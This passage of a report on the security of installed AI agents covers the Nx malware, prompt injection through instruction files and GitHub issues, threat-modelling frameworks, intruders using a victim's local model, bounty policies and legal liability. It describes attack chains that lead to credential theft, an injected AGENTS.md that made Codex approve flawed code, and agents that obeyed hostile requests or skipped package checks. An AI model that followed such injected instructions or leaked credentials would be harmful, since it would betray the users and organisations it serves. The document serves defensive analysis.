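Neither Nx row lists an AI component. An agent did fail to protect its user on some computers, and a narrower investigation could examine why. The main cause would be the permission settings, because the script could turn off the approval prompts when it started the agent. But fixing those settings would have prevented only the agent's search for files, not the theft of the GitHub tokens.

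Several checks at Cline probably failed in turn, from the model's judgement to the release workflow's reliance on a shared cache. Fixing any one of them in time would probably have stopped the attack. The failure to revoke the right token is the most useful one to identify, because revoking it would have worked however the thief got in and was still possible after Khan had published the flaw.

The AGENTS.md case is the most open to argument, since Forever Security sees nothing for vendors to patch. But a check can be missing because nobody designed it. Li and colleagues found that Codex and Claude Code give such files the same role as the user's own words, and that six of the other harnesses give them the higher system role. The role does not depend on who wrote the file. Asking before loading would interrupt developers, who open new projects constantly and might approve every request out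 of habit. A block on known malicious packages stopped this attack, but it would not stop a package that is not yet known.

A separate demonstration by Li and colleagues supports placing this kind of failure in the harness. They submitted code with a serious security flaw to a project that used Codex to review contributions, along with an instruction file that, under Codex's loading rules, replaced the project's own AGENTS.md. Codex followed the new file, skipped the flawed code and approved the contribution. Without that file, it would have reported the flaw.

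### Whether refusal counts as a check

The table does not list the model as a point of failure in the Nx attack. The agents received a request to search the victim's computer for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and some readers will object that a model that carries out such a request has failed, whatever else went wrong.

There is good evidence for this view. Claude refused almost a quarter of the Nx requests, so refusal was possible. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform* found that nearly all agents refused its malicious goals when the researchers stated them plainly. Models also differ in judgement under the same conditions. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), two Claude models encountered the same fake authorisation window while changing a computer's settings. Opus 4.5 recognised it as suspicious and ignored it, while Sonnet 4.5 clicked "Authorize". In another task, the user asked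 for help running an emailed script that would secretly steal credentials. Opus acted safely in all three runs and Sonnet in none. When changing only the model removes the harm, it is reasonable to locate the failure in the model's judgement.

The usual reply is that refusal is probabilistic, while an access check has to give the same answer every time. Even a very low failure rate can be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

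P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 0.5 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed attack may fail again when repeated and a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. The calculation still shows why a rate that looks excellent for a model would be unacceptable for a password check.

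Refusal also depends on how a request arrives. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put the same hostile content into either a tool's output or a tool's description. In 44.9 per cent of comparisons between two models, which model was more robust depended on where the content was placed. A company that chose between models by their refusal rates in one test might therefore have chosen the worse one for its own system.

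In the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform* tests, agents using OpenAI's and Google's harnesses often made a harmful tool call and only then refused the request. The researchers suspect this happens because those harnesses send several tool calls at once, leaving the model no chance to reconsider between them. If a log recorded only the final message, an evaluator would count such a case as a successful refusal.

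The model's input often doesn't identify who sent a request. When malware uses the victim's account to request a list of configuration files, the wording may be identical to the owner's. A sensible model would help the owner, so it would help the malware too. Only something outside the model, such as a check on which program started the agent, could distinguish the two requests.

The objection is therefore right when a request is harmful whoever makes it, or when the model could see warning signs. In those cases, an investigator should record the model's judgement as a failed check. The first Nx request, which asked for wallets and private keys, is a reasonable candidate, although an owner might want the same list before moving to a new computer. The later request for ordinary configuration files is a much weaker candidate.

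The reply is right that access should not depend on whether the agent refuses, especially when ordinary software could make the decision. Bagmar and Saraf saw an agent install a package with a deceptively misspelled name. When they asked whether it had verified the package, it described in full the checks it had skipped. Adding security advice to the prompt helped only with the kind of problem the advice named. A program that verified each package's name, source and version before installation closed most of the gap, and none of the four harnesses they tested included one.

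Such programs have limits too, because someone has to write rules that cover the attack. In tests by Choi and colleagues, a system that enforced rules on the agent's actions still let through 22 per cent of the forged-data attacks. Refusal is worth keeping for attacks the rules miss. Sometimes it is also the last defence, as it was on the computers where Claude refused the Nx malware's request.

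## Threat modelling for an installed agent

An investigator works backwards from an attack to the check that failed. Threat modelling starts earlier. Before anything has gone wrong, a team works out how an attack could happen and what to change. For an installed agent, it comes down to four questions:

1. What is worth protecting?
2. Who might attack it?
3. From what position would they start?
4. Which trust boundary would they have to cross?

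*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) includes among the assets to protect private data, the correct execution of tasks, and the limits on an agent's authority over files, credentials, tools and networks. An attacker can do harm without stealing anything, for example by making an agent push bad code.

The likely attackers affect how much effort to expect in an attack, but an agent can also leak data without an attacker. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence contractor who connected a personal coding agent with administrator credentials to the Pentagon's unclassified network. Over two months, the agent sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. A team cannot model the threats from an agent it does not know about, and such agents can be hard to find. The detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) combines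 several signs, such as running programs and recent network lookups, because each is ambiguous alone.

A trust boundary is where information or requests pass from something less trusted to something more trusted. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* identifies three recurring ones: between the user's instructions and the content the agent encounters while working, between trusted ways of running actions and outside tools, and between one task's memory and what persists afterwards.

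### Five attacker positions

An attacker's position is what they can do before the agent is involved. Position usually matters more than identity, because a defence against hostile web pages works the same way whoever wrote the page.

An attacker who writes content the agent reads can publish a web page, file a bug report or send an email, but has no access to the victim's machine. Without an agent, a person would have to read the text and act on it. Bagmar and Saraf point out that a developer might pause at a misspelled package name, while an agent may install the package without pausing. In *CARI* (2026), the attacker controls a live service that the agent consults during its task, such as a test server. This attacker has to wait for the agent to make contact, but can then adapt each reply to what the agent has done so far.

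The supplier of a tool or skill gets its code or instructions installed. An ordinary malicious package runs with the user's rights, but a malicious skill can also direct the agent in plain English, which a scanner looking for dangerous code may miss. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* acknowledges that no sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's privileges. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26 per cent of community-contributed skills. That figure counts flaws, so it does not show how many suppliers were hostile.

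Malware running as the user can read the user's files and start the user's programs. It may also be able to use the agent to reach services it has no login for, though how much this added access matters is disputed.

An attacker with a stolen session has copied a token or login cookie and uses it from another computer. A stolen session for an agent's account may expose every service connected to that account, whereas a stolen email session exposes one mailbox. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) found that OpenClaw kept login tokens in unencrypted files, so one theft could compromise all the user's messaging channels. If the account can send tasks to an agent on the victim's computer, as was possible with Claude Dispatch, the attacker may be able to run commands there too.

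Another user of a shared agent has permission to talk to it but not to see everything it can reach. Huang describes a setting that, if misconfigured, puts several people's private messages into one session, where the agent could reveal one person's information to another. OpenClaw does not accept vulnerability reports about cases where people who distrust each other share one host, so a company with such users has to give them separate installations.

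Attackers can move between positions. For example, an attacker who writes a bug report that gets an agent to run a program then has code running as the user.

### A developer's laptop

Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on a laptop and has connected it to a work email account. *AgentBouncer* (2026) notes that such an agent can usually read the passwords and keys on the machine. A simple threat model lists where hostile text could come in, what is private, and how data could get out.

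| Untrusted inputs | Private stores | Outbound channels |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Unpublished source code | Web requests |
| GitHub issues | Passwords and keys on the disk | Pushes to GitHub |
| Incoming email | The work mailbox | Outgoing email |
| Documentation in other people's packages | | |

A path takes one item from each column. For example, hidden text in a GitHub issue makes the agent read a cloud key and include it in a web request. With I inputs, S stores and C channels, the number of paths is:

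N = I × S × C = 4 × 3 × 3 = 36

Four inputs, three stores and three channels give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. Removing one channel or one store leaves 24, and removing one input leaves 27. Reaching zero requires removing all the inputs, all the stores or all the channels, which is the reasoning behind Willison's "lethal trifecta".

A single change can affect more than one column. Blocking the agent's web access removes web pages as an input and web requests as a channel, leaving 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 paths. The block has to cover every program the agent runs, because turning off a browsing tool achieves little if the agent can still send data from the command line. Disconnecting email removes an item from every column and leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 paths, a third of the original number, so email is the best connection to remove if the developer can do without it.

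### What the count leaves out

The count treats all paths alike, regardless of how likely they are or how much damage they could do. A path that exposes the key to a company's production systems counts the same as one that exposes an old newsletter. OpenClaw rates each of its main threats for likelihood and impact, which is more useful but depends on judgement. For example, it gives both credential theft and running an attacker's commands a medium likelihood and a critical impact, but ranks the first as a critical risk and the second as only a high one.

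An agent can cause harm without reading a secret or sending anything to an attacker, for example by deleting files or adding a flaw to the company's code.

The count also leaves out the steps along a path. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) describes two ordinary developer tools. The first reads credentials and writes them to a temporary report, and the second later reads the report and sends it over the network. A safeguard that checks each tool separately may find nothing wrong with either.

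Hegelich and colleagues tested this with 12 five-stage attacks and 12 ordinary software tasks. An idealised policy that checked each action in isolation missed four attacks. A cruder rule, which restricted the agent after it had read untrusted material, blocked ten ordinary tasks. Their own system, which tracks where the contents of each file came from, stopped all 12 attacks without blocking any ordinary task. The samples are small and the researchers built the attacks themselves, so this result is weak evidence that the system would stop unfamiliar attacks. The four attacks missed by the idealised policy are more informative, because the researchers had given it ideal rules for each task.

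### What STRIDE adds

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat that Microsoft developed in the 1990s. Applied to the laptop, it gives the following results.

| Category | Example on the laptop |
|---|---|
| Spoofing: pretending to be someone else | The agent accepts a stranger's comment as a project maintainer's |
| Tampering: making an unauthorised change | Hostile text adds a rule to the agent's memory |
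| Repudiation: denying an action when the records cannot settle it | The log attributes a push to the developer, who says that malware requested it |
| Information disclosure: revealing private data | The agent sends out a cloud key |
| Denial of service: making something unavailable | The agent fills the disk or uses up the account's credit |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining extra permissions | A stranger's bug report gets a command run as the developer |

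The path count covers only information disclosure, so the checklist adds five other kinds of harm. Repudiation is the easiest to overlook. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) apply the term to owners who refuse responsibility for what their agents did. In the laptop example, by contrast, the developer's denial may be true.

STRIDE works best when each part of a system has a fixed role. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, notes that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. In its example, a flight-booking agent that only looks up records in an internal database faces almost the same threats as an ordinary program would. If the agent also deals with outside vendors and approval systems, it may be a trusted insider in one exchange and a possible attacker in the next. The laptop agent is closer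 to this second version, so a team using STRIDE would need to analyse it separately in each role.

*STRIDE-AI* (2026) adapts the STRIDE categories to AI by extending tampering to contaminated training data and treating elevation of privilege as jailbreaking. The second change could be misleading for an installed agent, because a team looking only for jailbreaks would miss some attacks. For example, an attacker can use a bug report to make the agent run a command with the developer's permissions, even when the command contains nothing that would trigger a refusal.

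### What MAESTRO adds

Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) through the Cloud Security Alliance in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. The framework divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats to each. The layers are foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider agent ecosystem.

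Working through the layers helps an analyst notice parts of the laptop that are easy to miss with the other methods. The evaluation and observability layer, for example, includes leaks through logs. A coding agent's saved transcripts can contain source code, emails and keys that it read in earlier sessions. Adding these transcripts to the table as a fourth private store raises the count from 36 to 4 × 4 × 3 = 48. In 2026, Huang applied MAESTRO to OpenClaw and found a defence missing from the same layer, since nothing monitored the agent for unusual behaviour while it was running.

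MAESTRO does not make it obvious who would carry out an attack or in what order the steps would happen. A malicious email that leads to stolen credentials involves the model, framework and data layers, and an analyst has to connect the entries. Bishop Fox added actors and trust boundaries to its own analysis for this reason. Sorting by layer can also be ambiguous. Bishop Fox files the booking agent's excessive permissions under security and compliance in one example and under deployment and infrastructure in another. Some of the listed threats, such as price manipulation in an agent marketplace, have little to do with one developer's laptop.

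The layer numbers have also changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers in three domains. Layer 6 was security and compliance in the original. In the architecture behind v2, described in the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and governance begins at layer 8. A threat model that cites a layer by number should therefore name the version.

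### What the promptware kill chain adds

A kill chain describes an attack as a series of stages, so that defenders can look for places to interrupt it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware by exploiting an application's language model. On the laptop, their seven stages might look like this:

1. Initial access: the agent reads a GitHub issue containing hidden instructions.
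2. Privilege escalation: the text persuades the model to do something it would normally refuse.
3. Reconnaissance: the agent finds out which files and tools it can reach.
4. Persistence: the agent saves an instruction in its long-term memory.
5. Command and control: in later sessions, that instruction makes the agent fetch new orders from a web page.
6. Lateral movement: the agent commits the hostile text to a shared project, where colleagues' agents read it.
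7. Actions on objective: the agent sends out the keys.

Dividing an attack into stages adds time to the model. The path count treats a leak as one event, but an attack can stay dormant in the agent's memory, receive new instructions and spread to other people. Command and control requires persistence, so protecting the agent's memory could block both stages. Attackers can also skip stages, and Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that injection alone may be enough when the agent would carry out the request anyway.

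The paper covers 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. According to the abstract, at least 21 of them went through four or more stages, while the introduction gives the number as at least 15. The paper's table of incidents supports the higher figure. The 2023 attacks had two or three stages, and several later ones had five. Many of the entries are researchers' demonstrations, so part of this growth may reflect what researchers chose to attempt.

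The chain begins when a hostile prompt reaches the model, so it leaves out several ways to attack the laptop. For example, a start-up hook runs without the model, and a thief can use a stolen email token directly. Brodt and colleagues define privilege as the model's willingness to act, not as the permissions the developer has given it. They recognise that those permissions limit the damage, but the chain has no stage at which the developer would ask whether the agent needs email access.

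### If the attacker already runs code on the machine

All these methods face the same objection when the attacker's code runs as the user. Malware on the laptop can already open the developer's files and use the developer's programs, so an agent seems to give it nothing new. Chrome's threat model excludes such attackers for much the same reason. The Nx attack gives the objection some support, since the malware stole the GitHub tokens, the most damaging part of the theft, without an agent's help.

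The objection is weakest when the agent has connections that the malware lacks. Malware that calls the agent directly does not need an untrusted input, so only the stores and channels matter. The laptop's original three of each make 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. Suppose the GitHub login is on the disk but the agent's vendor keeps the email token on its own servers. Without the agent, the malware can take source code or keys and send them out by web request or GitHub, which accounts for four combinations. The other five involve reading or sending email, and the malware needs the agent for those unless it has another route to the mailbox. If it stole the browser's login cookies, for example, it could open the mailbox directly, and the agent would add little.

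In the October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, attackers used an AI tool to extend a foothold they already had. Binance's account, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, is that the attack began with a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool. According to Hegelich and colleagues, the attackers then used an internal AI tool to get from the compromised developer's machine to two more engineers, and eventually to the service that approved transfers from the exchange's online wallets. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to Cabral (2026) in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*.

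The Binance attackers already had code running on one computer, and the AI tool helped them reach other computers. The case shows that an agent can help such an attacker. However, a conventional remote-administration tool with the same permissions could have done this too, so the case does not show that the attack depended on the model's intelligence.

### Searching with the victim's own model

The attacker may also gain a search that adapts to an unfamiliar machine. Oesch and colleagues proposed using a victim's own language model this way in *Living Off the LLM* (2025). Their demonstration script looked for models already on the computer, chose the most capable and had it write the script's harmful functions. The finished program deleted files from a training dataset and ran again whenever the computer restarted. Because the script arrived without that code, a scanner would find it harder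 to recognise.

The demonstration has no measured success rate, and it depends on what the victim has installed, which an attacker cannot know in advance. Oesch and colleagues rank computers by exposure in four tiers: those with no local model, those with a model that strongly resists harmful requests, those with one that resists weakly, and those with an "uncensored" one that complies without persuasion.

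Fleshman and Lucas reduced that uncertainty in *Living off the Local Model* (November 2026) by using Gemini Nano, which Chrome installs on many computers. They also measured how well it does the tasks an intruder would want done.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find files containing credentials among convincing decoys | Found 93% of them; 65% of the files it flagged were correct |
| Find the same files among ordinary library code | Found 93%; 90% of flagged files were correct |
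| Detect personal data in emails from the Enron company | F1 score of 0.92 (1 would mean no misses or false alarms) |
| Sort photographs into ten types | 98% correct |
| Make the right tool call, or none when no tool fits | 86% correct |

The model's credential search would produce a higher share of false alarms on a real laptop, where credentials are rarer than in the tests. The researchers used 500 files, half of which contained credentials. If the test with library code was balanced in the same way, the model wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of harmless files. At that rate, if one file in a hundred on a laptop held a credential, only about one flagged file in twelve would contain one. The search would also be slow, taking about 39 hours to read 100,000 files one at a time at 1.4 seconds per prompt on a graphics card. An attacker would probably narrow the search with ordinary code first.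 The tests did not compare the model with a conventional program for finding secrets.

In the simulated theft described earlier, Gemini Nano did better with a numbered plan but still failed in nine of the 50 trials. In two, it found the key but copied a to-do list instead, and in the other seven, it misread the archive's password at first and ran out of steps. Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model plans unreliably but carries out an attacker's plan well. If the attacker has to supply the plan, much of the advantage over an ordinary script disappears, although the model can still do things that a simple script cannot, such as reading a password from a photograph.

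An attacker could also bring their own small model, as *Tiny Enough to Break In* (2026) proposes. Running it on the victim's machine would use a conspicuous amount of computing power. Using a model that is already installed avoids the download (2 to 4 gigabytes for Gemini Nano) but not the computation.

### How an agent looks to monitoring software

An agent may also help an intruder avoid notice. Companies monitor employees' computers with software that records events such as file changes and network connections. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this software records an agent writing a file but not the request that led to it. In those records, an agent saving its settings can look much like one collecting passwords.

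Their system, which Uber has used on more than 7,200 computers, fills this gap by reading the prompts, reasoning and tool calls that coding agents save locally. On a benchmark of 302 tasks, 42 of them malicious, it detected 67 per cent of the attacks with no false alarms. It is less suited to malware already on the machine. The sensor collects records once an hour, so a theft may be over before then, and malware with the user's permissions might edit the records first. Uber also uses controls that can block serious credential leaks immediately.

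Defenders can sometimes detect an intruder who uses an agent. Windows Defender flagged a version of Fleshman and Lucas's harness that could take screenshots and move the mouse, because it resembled a known attack kit. A simpler version written for the theft went undetected. Fleshman and Lucas suggest watching for a script that starts Chrome with a separate user profile, though they have not checked this against a real company's logs. *Tiny Enough to Break In* reports that its agent's repeated commands and dead ends were easy to spot in activity records.

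These findings justify keeping an entry in the laptop's threat model for code that runs as the user, limited to what the agent adds. The biggest addition is access to the mailbox and any other service whose login is not on the disk. A smaller one is faster searching, which depends on the model. The developer's company can protect the mailbox by requiring an approval that malware on the laptop cannot give, such as a confirmation on the developer's phone. It can also set an alert for when an unusual program starts the agent, such as a package installer, which rarely has a good reason to do so.

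## Who must repair the weakness and who bears the loss

A company can add approvals and alerts around an agent, but only the vendor can change the agent for everyone who uses it. Its decision to do so depends largely on whether it accepts that the agent has a flaw. The party that fixes the flaw is not necessarily the one that pays for the loss. A vendor may fix a flaw without owing the victims anything, and a bank may have to refund a theft it could not have prevented.

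### CVE and CWE entries

A CVE records a specific flaw in a particular product, such as CVE-2026-25253, the one-click takeover of OpenClaw. A CWE is a class of weakness, such as a missing permission check, which can occur in thousands of products. MITRE maintains the catalogues of both. Companies' scanners and repair schedules rely heavily on CVE numbers, so a weakness without one can easily go unnoticed.

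Several hundred organisations can issue CVE numbers. Microsoft and Google issue them for their own products, so the vendor is often the first to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability, though researchers can challenge a refusal. The CVE programme broadly defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. If the vendor's policy is that an agent follows any instruction file in its folder, an agent that follows a planted file arguably does not violate that policy.

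The CWE catalogue includes design mistakes as well as coding mistakes, so "working as designed" is a weaker objection there. Two of its entries come close to describing hijacked agents.

CWE-441, which has "confused deputy" in its title, covers a product that passes on a request without preserving who originally sent it, so that the product appears to be the source. It fits the finance sub-agent that pays an invoice because of a stranger's email. It fits less well when an agent deletes files on its own machine, because the agent does not forward the request to anyone. MITRE also acknowledges in its notes on the entry that most vulnerable programs already have the authority that an attacker misuses, so almost any attack could be called a confused deputy.

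CWE-1427, which MITRE added in 2024, covers products that build a model's prompt from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. Cline's issue-sorting workflow, which put strangers' issue titles into an agent's prompt, is a clear example. The entry's title uses the term "improper neutralization", which comes from older injection flaws. A programmer can make text harmless to a database by sending it separately from the command. No equally reliable method exists for language models, so a vendor can reduce this weakness but can rarely show that it is gone.

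Neither entry covers malware that starts the agent from the victim's account, because the malware's requests arrive through the same channel as the user's own. If the malware succeeds because approval prompts are off by default, CWE-1188, the entry for insecure defaults, is a better match.

### Which hijacks vendors accept as flaws

In March 2026 OpenAI launched a programme that pays researchers for reporting safety problems even if they do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of outside text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for them.

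The 50 per cent threshold helps OpenAI set aside flukes, but it is a poor measure of danger. An attack that works on one email in five has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The threshold would also have excluded the HalluSquatting attack on five of the six coding assistants that Spira and colleagues tested, though none of those was an OpenAI product.

Google seems to judge a prompt injection by its result. This would explain why SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections are outside Google's AI reward programme, while heise's *Google* reports that the programme accepts injections that the victim cannot see and that change the victim's account. Google's examples of qualifying attacks, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include text that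 makes Google Home unlock a door and text that gets an agent to send a summary of someone's email to the attacker. An injection that only makes the model say something strange is a content problem. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, direct those reports to the feedback button in each product, which records details such as the model version.

Google's older *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* excluded harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools. Under those rules, the Nx malware's use of Gemini to search for files would probably not have counted, because an ordinary command could have done the same. Google has since moved AI reports to the newer programme.

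Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems also focuses on results. The guide rates an injection higher if the attack exposes another user's data or acts on that user's behalf, especially if the victim does not have to click anything. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met that description, and Microsoft gave it a CVE number and a critical rating.

Anthropic's decisions on two reports are consistent with this approach. It rejected Silverfort's finding that any program running as the user could read Claude Code's stored credentials, an attack that requires already having the user's access to the machine. But it paid Forever Security for showing that a browser extension could take over Claude in Chrome and gain powers it would not otherwise have had.

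| Vendor | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside text that hijacks a victim's agent and causes harm or a leak, at least half the time | Jailbreaks, in the public programme |
| Google | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive information without approval | Injections that affect only what the model says; issues Google already knows about |
| Microsoft | Injections that expose another user's data or act on that user's behalf | Injections that affect only the attacker |
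| Anthropic | A browser extension that took over its agent | A program running as the user that read stored credentials |

A reward does not guarantee a public record, since three of the five BragJack findings earned a bounty but have no CVE entry.

### The dispute over unsafe defaults

Some attacks succeed even though the agent does exactly what its vendor intended. One example is an agent that obeys an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. Forever Security sees nothing for vendors to patch in this case and compares the agent to a browser that displays a phishing page.

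The comparison with phishing arguably supports the opposite conclusion. Browser makers responded to phishing by warning users about known fraudulent sites. Forever also points out that downloaded programs could run themselves until operating systems began to require the user's approval. In both cases the vendors reduced the danger even though their software already worked as designed.

Agent vendors could do something similar. Browsers on Windows and macOS usually mark files that came from the internet, and a harness could ask the user before loading an instruction file with that mark. This would block the website route that Forever demonstrated, unless the user approved the file. It would not protect someone who copies a hostile project with Git, which does not normally add the mark.

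Google faced the same dispute in November 2025, when it released the coding editor Antigravity. In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reports that, by default, the model decided which terminal commands were safe to run without user approval, and tools connected through MCP had no approval step. Rehberger had reported some of the same weaknesses six months earlier to the makers of Windsurf, the editor on which Google based Antigravity.

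According to Willison, Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues that it was working on, which made them ineligible for rewards. A researcher's account in the AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) describes Google's reply to another report as "expected behavior / a known issue". A vendor that calls something a known issue, rather than expected behavior, admits that it may need fixing. Researchers told only that a report is out of scope can't tell which the vendor means.

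Antigravity asked users whether they trusted a project before they opened it, but the security company Mindgard argues that this was not a real safeguard because users had to say yes to use the editor's main functions. In VS Code, a user can decline and still do most kinds of work.

Google handled a later report differently. Pillar Security found a prompt injection that bypassed Antigravity's Secure Mode, a setting for cautious users. CyberScoop reports that Google received the finding on 6 January 2026, fixed the flaw on 28 February and paid a reward. One likely reason is that the attack defeated a protection Google had promised. However, if vendors count only failures of promised protections as flaws, those that promise little protection will have few flaws to fix.

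The case for making vendors responsible for defaults is strong, because most users never change them and a single decision by the vendor protects everyone. Vendors can reply that constant approval requests annoy people, who then approve them without reading. As a compromise, Rehberger suggests letting read-only tools run automatically and requiring approval for tools that can do damage, but warns that even a read-only tool can leak data. Users have some responsibility too, particularly if they turn off a safeguard. Willison advises giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits, which users can do without waiting for the vendor.

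### Criminal and civil liability

Hijacking an agent can be a crime even if the attacker never logs in to the victim's computer. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers people who knowingly send code, information or commands and by doing so intentionally cause damage without authorisation. Federal law also allows prosecutors to charge someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had committed it directly. Prosecutors may also charge wire fraud if the attacker aimed to steal money. A court may order a convicted attacker to compensate the victim, but this helps only if the authorities can find the attacker and the attacker can pay.

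Victims often seek compensation from someone other than the attacker. The user, the employer, the agent's vendor, the supplier of a tool and the service that carried out the request may all have contributed to the loss. A civil claim against any of them usually requires a broken contract, a failure to take reasonable care, or a statute that assigns the loss. An employer is generally liable to outsiders for what its employees do in their work. The contract between a customer and a vendor often limits what the customer can recover.

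In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. The case is ongoing.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The case concerns the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law.

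On 9 March 2026 the district court ordered Perplexity to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had allowed. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

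At the hearing in June, one appeal judge suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Another asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August. McCarthy (2026) summarises its reasoning in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The CFAA applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and the court held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so on the facts before it, the user was the one accessing Amazon. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people who use agents into criminals. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the decision, arguing that large companies too often use the CFAA against newcomers offering useful tools.

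The ruling is narrow. According to ZwillGen, the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, or whether a developer could ever control an agent closely enough to count as the one accessing a site. FindLaw explains that in Comet, Perplexity's servers analyse a page and send instructions back to the user's browser. A court might reach a different result for an agent that logs in from its vendor's servers. The judges also expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for harm outside a contract).

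On 10 September the appeals court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon, which had just blocked Meta's Muse assistant from its store, filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Customers who send Muse to the store see a message saying that an unauthorised agent violates conditions they have agreed to.

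That approach could expose users to claims. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what legal position Perplexity's users are in if Perplexity is not responsible. Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what agent vendors do to help their users, since a vendor that does enough may become the legally responsible party.

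None of the agents in this dispute was hijacked, and the ruling does not settle who is responsible when one is. If an agent is a tool, and the person operating a tool is responsible for what it does, a bank could argue that a customer's hijacked assistant made a payment on the customer's behalf. The customer could reply that the attacker was operating the tool at that moment.

### When an agent's act counts as its user's

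In law, an agent is normally a person or organisation that agrees to act for someone else. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An AI agent therefore cannot take on a human agent's legal duties, and a court cannot make it pay for exceeding its authority.

Other laws nevertheless attribute an AI agent's actions to its user in many situations. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows programs to form a contract even if no person has reviewed their actions. Under the Act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person", which, according to the official commentary, includes acts of that person's software. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by software, provided that the software's action is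 legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

These rules work well when an agent orders the wrong size of shoes, because the user chose to delegate the purchase and the shop had no reason to doubt the order. The rules were not written for an agent following a stranger's instructions. A user could argue that a hijacked agent's order was the attacker's act, while an honest seller could argue that the user put the agent in a position to place it. The seller's case is stronger if the order looked normal. By analogy with human agents, a court might ask whether the user's conduct led the seller to believe that the agent had authority. An attacker who wrote the hidden instruction could not make the seller's argument.

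The UN's 2024 model law on automated contracting, which has legal force only in countries that adopt it, deals more directly with unexpected actions. Under it, a party cannot rely on an automated system's action if the other party could not reasonably have expected that action and the first party knew or should have known this. This would protect a user against a seller who noticed something suspicious, but not against one who had no warning.

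Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else caused the loss, which in a hijacking would often be true.

### Whether a hijacked payment is unauthorised

Payment law often matters more to a victim than contract law, because it can require a bank to refund the money without proof that the bank did anything wrong.

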